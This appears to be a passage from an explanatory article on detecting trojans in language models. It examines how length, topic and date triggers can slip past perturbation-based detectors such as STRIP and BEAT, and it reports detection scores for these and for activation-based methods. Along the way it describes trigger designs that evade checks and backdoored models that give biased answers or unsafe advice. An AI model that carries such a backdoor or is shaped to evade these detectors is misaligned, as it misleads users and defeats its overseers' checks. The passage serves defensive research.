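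An attacker can also make the trojan respond only to a narrow range of lengths. If that range is 90 to 100 tokens, adding 60 tokens to a trojaned input takes it out of the range and hides the trigger. Replacing words one for one would keep the length roughly constant and might preserve either kind of length trigger, but the researchers did not test this. They suggest that defenders write prompts with the same meaning at different lengths and look for abrupt changes in behaviour. This can work only if the defender already suspects that the trigger is length.

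A trigger is harder to preserve while perturbing the input when it is a topic. Suppose a model gives biased answers to any question about a certain company. Mixing in text on other subjects may disable the trojan if it activates only when the company is the main topic, and replacing most of the words may remove the topic altogether. Paraphrasing preserves the topic, but it also preserves the meaning of a clean question, so the model's answer may stay the same whether or not the input is trojaned. Ordinary users will also ask about the company, so a "clean" set collected from normal traffic may already contain triggers.

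If the trigger is a date that appears once in the user's message, replacing words will often delete it, while adding text leaves it in place unless the new text contains a conflicting date. Many applications put the current date in the system instructions that precede every message, so a trojan that activates on and after a certain day would affect all inputs from that day on. A threshold set before that day might catch the sudden change in every score, but one set afterwards would be calibrated to trojaned behaviour. None of the published measurements described here tests STRIP or BEAT with a topic or a date as the trigger.

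Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on a trigger that worked only on harmful requests containing the word "key", and BEAT's AUROC was 0.997. The incoming prompt contained both the trigger and "key", and BEAT added its probe without removing either, so the condition remained true. The result supports adding text rather than replacing it when the whole condition is in the prompt, but it provides little evidence about conditions that the added text can change.

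A defender with access to the model's internal activity can avoid the problem by examining that activity instead of changing the prompt. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looked for internal features shared by several kinds of trojan, including one that gives unsafe advice depending on the country. The best single feature reached AUROCs between 0.780 and 0.868 on four open models. These scores are well below BEAT's on the attacks BEAT was designed for, but the features covered trojans that refusals cannot reveal.
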